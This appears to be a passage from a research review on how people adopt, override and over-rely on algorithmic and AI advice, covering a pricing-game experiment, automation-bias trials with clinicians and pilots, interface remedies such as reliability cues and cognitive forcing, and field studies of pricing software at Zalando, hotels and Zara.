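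The algorithm was trained extensively in simulations against other algorithms, and it followed a fixed rule during the experiment. It started by charging 4 and continued to do so as long as both firms had charged 4 in the previous round. It charged 1 after almost any other outcome, and returned to 4 only after both firms had charged 1 in the same round. The period at 1 punished undercutting, so a rival earned more in the long run by staying at 4. Economists call it *collusion* when firms keep prices high in this way instead of competing, and it is bad for customers.

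Before deciding whether to use the algorithm, participants practised against it for 15 rounds and saw average profits from an earlier experiment. Firms in that experiment earned about 2,120 each when both used the algorithm and 1,313 each when neither did. When only one firm used it, that firm earned 1,190 and its rival earned 1,577. A participant who expected the rival to refuse the algorithm therefore had a financial reason to refuse it too, so refusal was not necessarily a sign of aversion.

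On average, participants adopted the algorithm in about 53% of cases under full delegation. Adoption was 29 percentage points higher when they could override the algorithm, and it fell over the five games in both conditions. In the table, the market price is the lower of the two firms' prices.

| Condition | Adoption, first game | Adoption, fifth game | Market price, first game | Market price, fifth game |
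|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | n/a | n/a | 2.52 | 3.12 |
| Full delegation | 70% | 47% | 3.16 | 2.72 |
| Recommendation | 86% | 77% | 2.09 | 2.22 |

The 29-point gap reflects more than a wish for control. Participants who adopted the recommendations gave up nothing, since they could use the suggested price to guess what a rival with the same algorithm would do and still charge whatever they wanted. Those who delegated fully could not reverse the decision for the rest of the game, even if the rival began to undercut them.

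### How overrides changed market prices

If both firms had always adopted the algorithm and followed it, the market price would have stayed at 4. Under full delegation, it did stay at 4 whenever both firms adopted the algorithm, but after the first game both did so in only about a quarter of markets. In about half, one firm used the algorithm and a person set prices for the other.

Many of these people exploited the algorithm's predictability. In 44 of 127 such markets, they charged 3 while the algorithm charged 4, then matched its price of 1 so that it would return to 4, and then undercut it again. The undercutter earns 180 and 30 in alternate rounds, an average of 105, which is less than the 120 from staying at 4. The strategy hurt the firms that had delegated to the algorithm much more. They earned 21.1 per round against it, compared with 90.4 in the mixed markets where it was not used.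 The undercutters had practised against the algorithm and had information showing that cooperation paid more, so Normann and colleagues conclude that they wanted to outperform their rivals. Firms that lost this way had good reason not to delegate again.

In the recommendation condition, both firms adopted the algorithm in 62% to 72% of markets, yet the average price in those markets was only about 2.5. Depending on the game, participants followed between 50% and 79% of recommendations to charge 4. When the algorithm recommended 1, they charged more in 32% to 43% of cases. Charging more than 1 might seem likely to raise prices, but it delayed the return to 4. An invented example with two adopters, A and B, shows how:

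| Round | Recommended price | A charges | B charges | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 180 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 60 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 120 | 120 |

A's override in round 1 triggers the low recommendation. B's override in round 2 prolongs it, because the algorithm recommends 4 again only after both firms have charged 1. Over the first three rounds, A earns 270 and B earns 30. Each could have earned 360 if both had followed every recommendation.

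In the experiment, low recommendations lasted 1.9 rounds on average, and 3.1 rounds when only one firm had adopted the algorithm. The first time the algorithm went back to recommending 4, only 37% followed it. Overrides may also have made it harder for firms to coordinate, because participants could not easily tell whether a rival was using the algorithm. Under full delegation, participants estimated the probability that the rival was using it at 81% on average when it was and 38% when it was not. With recommendations, the averages were 59% and 46%.

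People in the baseline condition gradually learned to keep prices high without any algorithm. By the fifth game, prices in the recommendation condition were clearly lower than in the baseline. The evidence that full delegation also lowered prices is weaker. The difference in the fifth game was significant in a regression but not in a simpler test that compared groups of participants (*p* = 0.11).

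In the fifth game, 77% of participants had switched the algorithm on, but this figure could be misleading about what the algorithm was doing, because its strategy worked only if both firms kept following it. Overrides cost the firms money and saved their customers money, so whether they were a failure depends on whether they are judged by the firms' interests or the customers'.

Normann and colleagues suggest that participants accepted the algorithm in general but rejected individual recommendations that looked costly. They compare this with a forecasting experiment by Prahl and Van Swol, in which a single visible error significantly reduced people's reliance on an algorithm's advice, while a similar error by a human adviser had little effect. Field evidence is needed to establish how often managers override real pricing systems and with what results.

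### Patients' reactions to AI checks

The way AI enters a professional's work may also affect that person's clients. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people online to imagine that they were patients having an ultrasound scan for a blood clot in the leg. Participants watched a video of a technician performing the scan, with two points at which something could go wrong. The experimenters randomly assigned them to one of three versions:

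- With no AI, the technician checked the scan against a reference book.
- With automatic AI, the system monitored the scan throughout and either confirmed that it was satisfactory or pointed out an error.
- With expert-requested AI, the system did the same check, but only when the technician asked for it.

About half of the participants saw the technician make and correct an error at both points. The others saw no errors. The AI was always right, and the scan always ended successfully. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to use the technician again.

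| Version | Average rating, no errors | Average rating, two errors |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4.59 | 4.07 |
| Automatic AI | 6.21 | 4.86 |
| Expert-requested AI | 4.67 | 4.26 |

These ratings measure would-be patients' willingness to return to an expert. They do not show whether technicians would adopt either kind of AI or keep using it.

The version affected the ratings overall, but the finding that automatic AI had a clear advantage only after an error-free scan is exploratory. Kim and colleagues combined their data with an earlier experiment on academic advising and tested whether the effect of the AI depended on both the setting and the expert's errors. This main test narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.054). They then found the difference in the error-free scans through follow-up analyses they had not preregistered. Each of the six groups in the ultrasound experiment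 had fewer than 30 people, so the result needs replication.

Participants disagreed about a technician who asked the AI for help. Among the 27 people who saw such a technician make no errors, seven gave a rating of 1 or 2 and 14 gave a 6 or 7. In written comments, some took the request as a sign of uncertainty or inexperience, while others considered it careful. Setting may also matter, because participants in the ultrasound experiment thought the technician more expert with automatic AI than in the other two versions, but there was no such difference in the advising data.

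On-demand advice takes effort to request, and if real patients react in the same way, a technician who worries about looking unsure might also avoid asking for it while the patient is watching. This is speculation, because no technician in the experiment had to make that choice.

### From one session to months of professional use

Participants in all these experiments made their choices within a single session. The laboratory forecasting tasks took about 20 minutes and the ultrasound study about 14. Even then, first choices could be a poor guide to later ones. Under full delegation in the pricing game, adoption fell by almost a third between the first game and the fifth. It would make little sense to extend that trend to months of work, because much of the decline probably came from rivals who exploited the algorithm, and a doctor using a diagnostic tool, for example, has no such rival.

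Laboratory tasks also leave out most of the effort that deployment can add or remove. Participants had no other work to do, the algorithm's answer appeared on the screen when they needed it, and they could change it by typing a different number. An experiment that measures only the initial choice would also miss habituation, as when a hotel manager is approving room prices without reading them by the third month.

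Feedback also differs between the experiments and professional work. In most of the forecasting experiments, participants learned the right answer or their average error within minutes. Professionals may wait months for an outcome or never learn it, as when a doctor decides against a biopsy. Their aversion to algorithms could therefore be weaker, because they see fewer of the algorithm's errors.

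The participants were mostly students and online workers with no expertise in the task and only small sums at stake. Professionals may know things that the algorithm does not, and Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that tight limits on adjustment might not improve accuracy in such cases. They say research with professional forecasters would be especially informative. Employees may also have no choice about adopting a system, because their employer has already decided.

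The experiments are more informative about first choices than about continued use. Permission to override raised uptake by 21 to 44 percentage points in the student forecasts and by 29 points in the pricing game. Separate teams ran these experiments, and the tasks were very different. An organisation that wants people to try a system therefore has good reason to let them change its output. To find out whether people would keep using it, researchers would have to randomly assign working professionals to different terms of use and follow up after the extra support had ended. They would need to record how often people still used the system, which recommendations they overrode and whether those overrides were right.

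## Experiments on over-reliance and how to reduce it

People who agree to use AI advice can still rely on it too much or too little. Experimenters can measure over-reliance by planting errors in the advice and counting how often people accept them. They can also vary how they deliver the advice and test whether decisions improve.

### Wrong instructions and missing warnings

In the 1990s, the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues studied over-reliance in simulated flights and distinguished two kinds of mistake. A *commission error* is following a wrong instruction from the automation without checking it, or despite evidence against it, as when a doctor signs a prescription for ten times the right dose because the software suggested it. An *omission error* is failing to notice a problem because the automation did not report it, as when a doctor prescribes a dangerous combination of drugs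 because no warning appeared.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared 80 students who did a simulated flight task with or without an automated aid. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and several gauges. The aid announced events and told students which button to press. Students who had the aid knew that it could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

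According to Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Even so, they responded correctly to more events overall (88.7 of 100, compared with 83.7), because the aid helped them with the 88 events it handled correctly.

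In a second experiment, Skitka tested several remedies on 144 students. Errors did not fall significantly when students had a second crew member, were told that they had to verify every instruction, or saw the word "Verify" displayed beside each one. Training students about the two kinds of error reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but had no effect on omission errors.

Professional pilots made commission errors too. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, even though the experimenters had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire. The pilots later said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports that students and pilots who felt accountable for how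 they used automation checked it more often and made fewer errors, although people who feel accountable may also be more careful in general.

Background checking makes omission errors more likely, while automatic acceptance and hasty review make commission errors more likely. A hospital that counts only how often doctors accept wrong recommendations will miss the omission errors.

### Doctors given deliberately wrong advice

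Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested whether doctors trained in AI would still accept wrong advice from a language model (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). The trial ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output.

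Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional sources. The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to receive recommendations with serious errors inserted in three of the six cases, while the other half received unaltered recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

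Reviewers scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. They gave points for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and next steps.

| Measure | Unaltered advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

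These averages probably understate the effect on physicians who read the wrong advice, because some never consulted ChatGPT and half of the cases contained no planted error. Letting physicians choose whether to consult ChatGPT and giving them 20 hours of training were not enough to protect them.

However, the drop alone does not measure over-reliance. *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, describes only two planned groups, both receiving AI advice. Suppose that 60% of doctors would diagnose a case correctly without help and that good advice raises this to 90%. If doctors recognised and ignored bad advice, they would still be right only 60% of the time. The groups would then differ by 30 percentage points even though nobody had relied on a wrong answer. A group without AI advice would show whether flawed advice makes doctors worse than they are on their own.

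Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu also object that wrong information from any source harms reasoning. A wrong diagnosis in a referral letter might mislead a doctor just as much as one from ChatGPT. To distinguish this effect from automation bias, researchers would need a control group that received the same flawed text but believed a human colleague had written it. If this group scored as badly as the group that believed the text came from ChatGPT, the wrong information would explain the result. If it scored better, doctors would be giving extra weight to software.

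Doctors may accept a language model's errors because they defer too much to software, or because they tend to accept any plausible text. Both put patients at risk, but the remedies differ. Teaching doctors about the weaknesses of language models might reduce their deference to software. It would do less about a general tendency to accept plausible text, so a hospital would need to catch the errors before doctors read them.

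Radiologists have shown larger drops in a simulated task. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. This was an unusually hard test, because 30% of suggestions were wrong straight after a perfect start. The comparison also has the same weakness as the Pakistani trial, since part of the gap comes from losing the help of a correct suggestion.

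Evidence from working clinics is less alarming but also less direct. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot called PreA. A classifier performed close to chance at distinguishing notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who did not. This suggests that doctors were not simply copying the chatbot's assessments. But the notes would also look alike if doctors had ignored the chatbot, and the result does not show how doctors would respond if the chatbot made a serious error.

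### Cues about reliability

One remedy is to leave the advice visible and tell users how far to trust it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. As in the first trial, three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors, but this time both groups received the flawed advice.

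A randomly chosen group also saw two cues. The first showed ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to give physicians realistic expectations. The second rated the recommendation for each case with a number and a coloured traffic light. The researchers produced this rating by averaging assessments from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

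The cues helped, but the confidence interval includes both a trivial benefit and a large one. Because the physicians saw both cues together, the trial can't show whether the general accuracy figure contributed anything. Nor can the two trials be safely compared to conclude that the cues undid about half of the 14-point drop in the first, because the second used a newer model and had no group with error-free advice.

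The errors in the experiment may also have been easier for the traffic light to detect than those in a hospital would be. The researchers planted the errors, so the three other models had a good chance of disagreeing with them. When a language model makes its own mistake, other models may make the same one, and the light could then be green beside a wrong diagnosis. A physician who had learned to check only the red and amber cases would be more likely to miss that error than one who had no light.

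### Withholding advice

A system that can recognise its doubtful predictions could instead hide them and leave the decision to the user. Researchers call this *selective prediction*. They have mostly evaluated it in simulations, assuming that when advice is withheld, people decide just as they would without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption with 259 US clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*.

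The clinicians decided how to treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. Its three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and a patient can have any combination of them. An AI model gave a separate score for each cause. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For those six, a randomly chosen half of the clinicians saw every score. The other half saw a message that the model "defers to you" wherever the researchers had chosen to withhold a score.

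The researchers used the known diagnoses to hide every wrong prediction and a few correct ones, so about 89% of the hidden predictions were wrong. A real system has to estimate which of its predictions are wrong, usually from its own uncertainty. The experiment therefore tested how clinicians respond to withholding when the system is very good at detecting its errors. The table covers only the conditions for which the researchers had marked a prediction as potentially harmful.

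| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The harmful predictions | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the AI deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong predictions eliminated almost all of the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed treatments. It restored less than half of the lost accuracy, although the remaining gap from unaided performance was not statistically significant. Missed treatments may be the more harmful error in respiratory failure, so care at a hospital could get worse even if overall accuracy improved.

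The deferral message seems to have affected clinicians. The model of final accuracy may therefore be too optimistic here, because it assumes that people who see no advice perform as they would unaided. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians took deferral as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though everyone in this group had confirmed that it did not mean this. Clinicians may also have focused on the causes that had a visible score. Both explanations resemble Skitka's omission errors.

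Experience with decision support may limit the increase in missed treatments when the AI defers. Among clinicians who had used such tools before, the rate of missed treatments was 2 percentage points higher with deferral than without AI, compared with 13 points among those who had not. The subgroup analysis was exploratory, and the experienced clinicians were also older and more likely to be physicians. Still, a hospital that withholds predictions could reasonably train staff on what a missing prediction means before it starts using the system.

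Withholding some advice can also change how people respond to the rest. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people each made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Each decision had two equally good options and several clearly worse ones. Participants chose, saw the AI's message and could then change their answer. One group received advice every time. The other group saw "No advice available" instead on two randomly chosen decisions in the middle of the session. The advice was always sound, and participants never learned whether they had chosen well.

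The researchers then measured how often people switched to the recommended option in the last two decisions, for which both groups received advice.

| Participants | Advice every time | Advice sometimes withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% in self-rated financial skill | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The effect differed significantly between the two groups, but the small decline among the less confident participants could be due to chance. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the rise among self-rated experts to lower mental effort, because these participants had fewer recommendations to reconcile with their own opinions. Their acceptance fell over the session when the AI always gave advice, and fell less when it withheld some. Bad advice cannot explain this fall, because the AI gave none, but the session covered only eight decisions in about 15 minutes.

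The design makes the result harder to interpret. In the decisions where one group saw no advice, the AI recommended the alternative good option to the other group, so participants who had already chosen well received a pointless suggestion to switch. The benefit of withholding advice may have come more from removing these suggestions than from silence itself. For the same reason, self-rated experts who rejected advice in the last two decisions may have lost nothing. Exploratory results suggest that withholding advice also made experts more likely to accept advice that would have improved their choice, which is better evidence that withholding advice reduced under-use.

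### Advice before or after the doctor's judgement

Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 US physicians to diagnose written cases using conventional resources, with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

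The physicians may have rejected good answers or never obtained them. They had an ordinary chatbot and had to decide what to ask it, and Goh and colleagues proposed poor prompting as one explanation. In the model of final accuracy, poor prompting would mean a low *u*, because physicians did not see the advice the chatbot could have given. Rejecting good answers would mean a low *r*. Training people to trust AI would address only a low *r*.

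Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tried to solve both problems by fixing the steps of the consultation. They instructed a version of GPT-4 to analyse the case, list where its analysis agreed and disagreed with the doctor's, and criticise each diagnosis. Doctors pasted in the whole case, so the result depended less on their skill at asking questions. The researchers randomly assigned 70 physicians to either an AI-first group, who saw the model's analysis before answering, or a doctor-first group, who wrote their own answers, submitted them with the case, and could then revise them.

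| Way of working | Average score |
|---|---|
| Conventional resources only | 75% |
| Doctor first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then doctor | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The AI-first and doctor-first groups did not differ significantly in overall score, though the trial was too small to detect a difference of a few points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher. The score for conventional resources comes from the doctor-first group's initial answers, so some of that group's improvement could be due to looking at the case a second time rather than to the AI.

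Comparing this trial with the earlier one by Goh and colleagues somewhat supports the idea that deployment matters as much as accuracy. Both trials used the same cases and scoring. Unaided doctors' scores were similar across the two trials, as were the AI's own scores. Yet doctors gained 7 to 10 points from the structured consultation and almost nothing from the ordinary chatbot. However, doctors were not randomly assigned between the trials, and the share who had never used generative AI fell from 32% in the earlier trial to about 8% in the later one.

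Asking the doctor to answer first had an unexpected drawback, because the model received the doctor's answers and tended to repeat them. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the model's list in 48% of doctor-first cases, compared with 3% of AI-first cases. The model sometimes did this even when instructed to disregard the doctor's input. A doctor who took such agreement as independent confirmation would be overconfident. Developers could avoid this by having the model finish its analysis before it receives the doctor's answers.

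The trial does not show which order better prevents over-reliance, because the researchers planted no errors. The AI was also more accurate than the unaided doctors, so following it more often would raise their average score even if they also followed its mistakes. An experiment on order would need mistakes frequent enough to measure, as in Skitka's cockpit tasks and the Pakistani trial.

In the doctor-first group, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose after AI advice in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. More than 95% of participants said they would use the tool in their daily work. They had volunteered for a study of AI and had used the tool for an hour, so their answers are weak evidence that they would keep using it.

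### Making people think first

Asking for an initial answer is an example of *cognitive forcing*, which means interrupting quick, habitual judgement to make a person think about the case. Clinicians used it before AI, for example in checklists and pauses to consider another diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied it to AI advice in an online experiment with 199 people.

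Participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient with the most carbohydrate with a similar-tasting one that had less. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly in 75% of cases. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a warning when the AI was uncertain. Others used one of three forcing designs:

- With on-demand advice, they had to click to see the suggestion.
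- With an initial decision, they had to choose for themselves before the suggestion appeared.
- With a delay, they had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion.

When the AI was wrong about which ingredient to remove, people followed its suggestion 64% of the time if they saw it immediately. The forcing designs reduced this to 48%. They also raised the share of correct answers in these cases from 8% to 27%, which is less than halfway to the 49% that people got right without AI. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another.

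Across all questions, forcing barely changed accuracy. People identified the right ingredient 57% of the time with it and 56% without it. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy from roughly 72% to 67% on the questions the AI got right. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) likewise notes that forcing reduced reliance on both correct and wrong advice. In the model of final accuracy, both *r* and *s* fell, which helps only if wrong advice is frequent or especially harmful.

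The evidence that people disliked the forcing designs is mixed. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes a trade-off in which stricter designs improve decisions but are less usable. In the original experiment, participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. But when asked whether they would like to use the system frequently, they gave the forcing designs an average of 3.62 out of 5 and the others 3.78, which was not a significant difference. The stronger evidence for the trade-off is that people who liked and trusted their system more did worse when the AI was wrong. This correlation may partly reflect differences between people, since someone who is enthusiastic about AI may both like the system and follow its mistakes.

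Forcing also helped some people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues measured *need for cognition*, or how much a person enjoys mental effort. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct replacements from 2% to 11% among people high in need for cognition. Among those low in it, the rise from 3% to 6% was not significant. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a later experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on psychiatric assessments of violence risk, particularly among people low in need for cognition. Forcing may achieve little if people don't want to think or the task gives them no way to check the answer.

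Recent experiments have tested whether people use AI less when it requires more effort from them. In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) asked 398 people to write an essay about the four-day working week. From the start, one group could ask a chatbot to write text, while another had no AI. A third group began with a chatbot tutor that unlocked text generation only after the writer had stated a position and at least one supporting argument. For a fourth group, text generation unlocked at the same times as for the third, regardless of what the person had written.

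People who had to earn access submitted more prompts than either of the other groups with AI. They spent longer writing and reported more effort, but took less time to check a set of AI-generated passages for errors, so total time did not differ significantly. The fourth group's results suggest that the delay alone did not cause the extra prompts. This comparison is less reliable than the others because the researchers recruited the fourth group afterwards instead of assigning people to it at random.

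*Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested six ways of adding effort to a chatbot conversation, with 24 people doing writing tasks. The added steps consistently increased people's workload and the time they took, but also made them feel more ownership of the text.

None of these experiments tested whether people would keep using a more demanding tool for months. Su and colleagues paid participants $30 for a session of about an hour, and participants who wanted help from the study's chatbot had to accept its conditions. An employee who finds the extra step tiresome can stop opening the tool or paste the task into another chatbot. Employees who keep using the tool may learn to give the prompt a token answer. An hour is also too short to test whether forcing would prevent habituation, which could explain why radiologists came to disagree with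 AI less often or why programmers came to check AI-written code less closely.

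## Field evidence from pricing, stock and case assignment

Retailers, hotels and public agencies often record both what their software recommended and what their employees did. These records cover weeks or years of ordinary work, whereas the laboratory test of delegation and override in a pricing game ended within a session. Researchers can also use them to compare systems that behave differently when the user takes no action.

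### Three pricing systems and their defaults

At Zalando, an online fashion retailer, an algorithm's price takes effect unless someone changes it (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024, *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*). Each week, software forecasts demand for every product in every country at 15 possible discounts, then picks the discounts that should earn the most profit while meeting a revenue target. Category managers, each responsible for part of the range, such as men's outdoor sportswear, see the result and can propose a deeper discount. During the study period, they changed about 7% of daily prices. These prices accounted for about 15% of revenue and 7% of profit.

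Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2023), in *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied nine hotels where an outside company recommends a price for each room and arrival date. The old price stays until the manager acts. The manager can accept recommendations with a single click, but has to open another screen and type in each price to set a different one. On average, managers changed a price every 35 days, while the recommendation changed every seven days.

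At the clothing chain Zara, software recommends price cuts during end-of-season clearance sales, and a manager for each country decides. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) analysed seven of these sales, from 2010 to 2013. In the first sale, managers kept the recommended price in 61.0% of decisions in countries where Zara owned the stores, compared with 46.4% in countries where a franchise partner owned them.

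| | Zalando | Nine hotels | Zara |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the manager does nothing | The algorithm's price takes effect | The old price stays | The recommendation has no effect |
| Observed behaviour | Managers changed 7% of daily prices | Prices changed every 35 days, recommendations every 7 | Managers followed 61.0% of recommendations in own-store countries and 46.4% in franchise countries |
| Scale of the task | About 39,000 products in an average category | Every room and arrival date in a hotel of about 50 rooms | Hundreds of prices a week per country |
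| Aim of the software | Profit, given a revenue target | Hotel revenue | Clearance revenue |

These figures measure different things. The 7% at Zalando does not mean that managers agreed with the other 93% of prices, because nobody can examine tens of thousands of products a week. In the hotel sample that Garcia and colleagues analysed most closely, 84% of the new prices managers set matched the recommendation exactly. That figure excludes prices managers left unchanged, so a hotel could still charge an outdated price for most of the month.

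### What happened when Zalando blocked overrides

Huelden and colleagues blocked some of the category managers' price overrides at Zalando to test whether overrides helped the company. To limit the risk to the business, the first experiment included only the half of overrides whose predicted profit margin compared worst with that of the algorithm's price. It covered 32,897 products in 12 countries and lasted 15 days. The researchers randomly chose which clusters of similar products would get the managers' discounts as usual and which would keep the algorithm's price. The managers did not know about the experiment.

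The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days. This time, the researchers blocked every override in the treatment group, whatever its predicted quality. The table shows how blocking changed each outcome.

| Products compared | Price | Sales | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, overrides predicted to be poor | +30% | −65% | −60% | +237% |
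| Second experiment, all products with overrides | +14% | −39% | −38% | −13% (not significant) |
| Second experiment, worse half of overrides | +14% | −27% | −21% | +11% (not significant) |
| Second experiment, better half of overrides | +14% | −50% | −51% | −32% |
| Second experiment, whole range | −0.3% | −6% | −4% (not significant) | −4% (not significant) |

Blocking the overrides predicted to be poor clearly raised profit in the first experiment, but the 237% gain is hard to interpret. Without the block, one half of the products would have made a profit and the other half a loss, so the percentage compares the gain with a baseline in which profits and losses partly cancel out.

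Part of the problem was that category managers set the same discount for a product in every country. This saved them work but ignored differences in demand that the algorithm took into account. When the researchers blocked the overrides, discounts for the same product varied more between countries. Zalando already had a second check on overrides, but it could not catch this kind of mistake because pricing managers approved discounts in batches that could contain thousands of products and looked only at whether the overall level of discounting suited the country.

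Blocking all overrides cut revenue by 38% among the products that managers had tried to discount, with no significant effect on profit. That average includes both good and bad overrides. Blocking the better half reduced profit by about a third, so the managers had been right to intervene on many of these products. They may have known about a fashion trend that had not yet appeared in the sales data.

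The software could identify a manager's good price even though it had not chosen that price itself. Huelden and colleagues think this is because of the algorithm's safety limits, such as a maximum price change from one week to the next. These limits protect the company from bad forecasts, but they also rule out some profitable discounts. A manager can go beyond them, and the software's forecast can then help check the manager's price.

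Zalando could therefore keep automatic acceptance, allow overrides and block only those with poor forecasts. The evidence for this policy is uneven. The worse half of overrides in the second experiment corresponds most closely to the sample in the first, yet the profit gain in that half was small and could have been due to chance. Two weeks is also a short time to measure profit in fashion retail, because blocking a discount leaves more stock unsold, and the company may have to sell it more cheaply later in the season, after the experiment has ended.

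### Why hotel managers rarely updated prices

Most of the hotels were family-run, so their managers had good reason to want accurate prices, but they spent only a small part of their week on pricing. Garcia and colleagues explain the delays with a model in which giving attention to prices takes effort.

In the model, the best price has moved since the last update by *x* + *y* + *z*. The algorithm knows *x*, for example from bookings and competitors' prices. The manager can find out *y* and *z*, but only by spending time:

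1. The manager sees the current price and the recommendation at no cost.
2. The manager can leave the price alone or pay an attention cost to think about it. Thinking about it brings *y* to mind, for example that the hotel's chef is away.
3. The manager can then copy the recommendation, or pay a further cost to work out *z* and set any price.

Lost profit grows with the square of the gap between the actual price and the best price, so doubling the gap quadruples the loss. A small change in the recommendation is therefore rarely worth the manager's time, but a large one may be. The records fit this pattern. The chance that a manager changed the price on a given day was below 1% if the recommendation had not changed since the last update, and above 11% if it had moved by more than 10%.

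Large changes in the recommended price also made managers more likely to copy it. When they updated a price after the recommendation had moved by more than 10%, they copied the recommendation 95% of the time. This differs from many theories of advice, in which people become more sceptical as the advice becomes more extreme. Garcia and colleagues argue that busy managers notice only large changes and then have no time to work out a different price.

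The model also predicts that the company behind the algorithm will exaggerate its recommended price changes. The company wants its clients to earn more because it advertises their results to attract new customers. It bears none of the manager's effort, so it would like prices to change more often than the manager does. In an invented example, a room is priced at €100, the best price given the algorithm's information is €110, and the loss is the square of the gap between the actual and best price. If the manager does nothing, the loss is 100 units. If the company recommends €112 and the manager copies it, the loss is only 4 units. The company therefore gains from a small exaggeration if it makes the manager act more often.

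The manager in the model knows that the company exaggerates but cannot easily stop it. If the manager expects changes to be inflated by a factor of 1.2, they interpret a recommendation of €112 as €110. They would interpret an honest recommendation of €110 as only about €108, and would be less likely to update the price. The company therefore has no reason to become honest on its own. It exaggerates up to the point where the harm from copied errors outweighs the benefit of more frequent updates.

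Garcia and colleagues estimated the factor of 1.2 for the nine hotels together. They did not have access to the algorithm, so they inferred the exaggeration from how managers behaved. When managers typed in their own prices, a 1% change in the recommendation went with a change of only about 0.72% in the price. Managers who discount an inflated number would behave this way, but so would managers who are cautious about moving far from a familiar price, even if the company did not exaggerate.

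Garcia and colleagues then used the fitted model to simulate handing the hotels' pricing over to the algorithm. The existing arrangement recovered only 1% to 3% of the profit that a hotel would lose through mispricing if it never changed its prices. Full delegation would recover between 4% and 36%, depending on the hotel. About 80% of the gain from delegation would come from more frequent updates, 10% from honest recommendations and 10% from saving the manager's effort.

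No hotel made this change, so the gains are model predictions rather than measured results. They are also shares of the loss from mispricing, not of total profit. The model also assumes that the algorithm's information about the best price is correct, although incomplete. In the model, delegation with honest prices therefore never does worse than leaving prices alone, but a real algorithm can misread a local event and set a worse price than the old one.

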